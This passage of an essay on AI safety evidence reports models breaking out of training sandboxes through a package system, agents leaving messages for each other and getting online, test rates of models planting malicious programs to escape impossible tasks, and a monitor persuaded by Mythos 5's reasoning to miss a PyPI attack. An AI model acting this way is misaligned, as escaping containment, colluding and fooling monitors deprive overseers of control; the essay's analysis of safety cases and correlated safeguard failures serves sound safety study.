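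The numbers are hard to interpret too. The first review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which included a break-in. At that rate, about one in 23,500, a batch of 1,000 runs would have contained no break-ins 96% of the time. But many of the runs may not have had a working internet connection, and four of the six were repeats of one exercise, so the rate is weak evidence of what a model would do with a connection and an impossible task.

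Anthropic put several models through a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. The table shows the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious program. Anthropic also tested two smaller Sonnet models, which did so in 27% and 12% of runs.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
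| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Anyone who judged Mythos 5 by the earlier Opus models would have greatly underestimated how badly it would behave. Yet the newer models did much better than Mythos 5, as supporters of iteration would hope. The software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The newer models also did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was fake, so it is hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

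### Combining the two in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months after the Hugging Face incident, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour, which makes them harder to write than in those fields.

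A simple safety case might claim that no model will reach the internet during a training run. The argument from mechanism would be that the computers have no route to it. The argument from track record might be that attackers tried to break out 3,000 times in varied ways and failed each time, which puts the upper bound on the success rate near 0.1% for attackers of that ability. The case would also list its assumptions, such as that each agent works alone.

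OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July. But the sandbox was connected to the package system, which was connected to the internet, so anyone who could exploit the flaws along that route could get out of the sandbox. A reviewer tracing the connections might have questioned this setup even if every attempted escape had failed, though the problem is easier to see in hindsight.

Writing down assumptions also gives people a reason to stop when one proves false. An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and getting online in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant what the team had seen was. If "agents work alone" had been a written condition of continuing, the company could have paused at the first message, seven weeks before it discovered the break-in.

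A safety case can still understate risk if it assumes that safeguards fail independently. Under that assumption, three safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 would all miss the same attack one time in a million. But if one in ten of the attacks that beat the first safeguard also beat the other two, all three would miss one attack in 1,000.

Anthropic found a real case of two safeguards failing for the same reason. When one of its monitoring systems could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the PyPI attack. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The argument Mythos 5 had used to justify the attack had also persuaded the monitor.

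OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's current plan to contain models during research, test their alignment and watch them closely when staff use them, and protect against misuse after release. A safety case for each stage could combine the track record from the previous stage with reasons to think that record still applies. But a company that judges its own safety cases has an obvious reason to be lenient, which is an argument for outside reviewers.

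### Investors or research culture?

Early investors often fund companies based on predictions, as Anthropic asked them to do in its 2023 pitch deck, so venture capital probably did not teach AI companies to trust only track records.

A more plausible version is that investors encourage an uneven standard, in which a good theory is enough to support a promised benefit but not a warning of danger. OpenAI's statement on safety could fit this. OpenAI expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, though no such system existed, but on alignment it declined to assume that theory alone could predict the challenges ahead.

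OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because it had better data for the first forecast. In 2019, researchers who later founded Anthropic measured how language models improve with more computing power and data, and companies had watched the trend continue for years. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for AI catastrophes, and one would come too late to be useful.

Machine learning researchers also valued experimental results long before venture investors funded frontier models. From the late 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA had speech-recognition teams compete on the same test data. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won a contest to recognise objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15% against 26% for the runner-up. Many researchers then switched to neural networks, although nobody could fully explain why they worked so well. Ilya Sutskever,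 one of the network's three creators, later co-founded OpenAI. Researchers with that experience had reason to trust results over theories without any influence from investors.

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 is the most detailed evidence of how such habits affect a safety decision. Some early training exercises gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure. The mechanistic argument for them was clear, since a model that learns to stop is less likely to break in somewhere. But Anthropic had little experimental evidence that the exercises would help, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

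Anthropic trained one version of a model with the exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later experiment, adding a wider set of exercises reduced the model's average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, where 1 is best.

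A critic of venture capital could say that Anthropic wanted proof that the safety exercises worked but accepted staff opinion about usability, which customers pay for. But a university laboratory might also have dropped a method that had weak evidence behind it and an apparent side effect. Anthropic doesn't mention investors in its account, and its staff were judging which model users would prefer, so competition for customers could explain the choice without any habit learned from fundraising.

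An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers would show participants short arguments about an AI system that nobody has built and ask how much money or delay each argument justified. They would randomly vary whether an argument predicts a benefit or a danger, and whether it relies on a mechanism or a track record. The participants would include founders who had pitched to venture investors, laboratory heads at Google DeepMind and Meta who never had to, and academic machine learning researchers with no shares in AI companies.

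If research culture is the main cause, founders, laboratory heads and academics should all discount theoretical arguments about equally, whether the arguments concern benefits or dangers. If pitching matters, founders should be more likely than laboratory heads to accept theories about benefits but demand a track record before accepting claims about dangers. If founders and laboratory heads apply this uneven standard equally but academics don't, the likelier cause is a stake in the industry's success, regardless of who supplies the money.

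People who already think this way may be more likely to start companies, so researchers should also test the same people before and after they raise money. Company records would be a useful check on what people say in an experiment. For decisions like the one about Mythos 5, where the evidence was weak on both sides, researchers could count how often managers asked for more proof before adding a safety measure and how often they did so before adding a feature. A company funded by donations would make a good comparison if it competed for the same customers.
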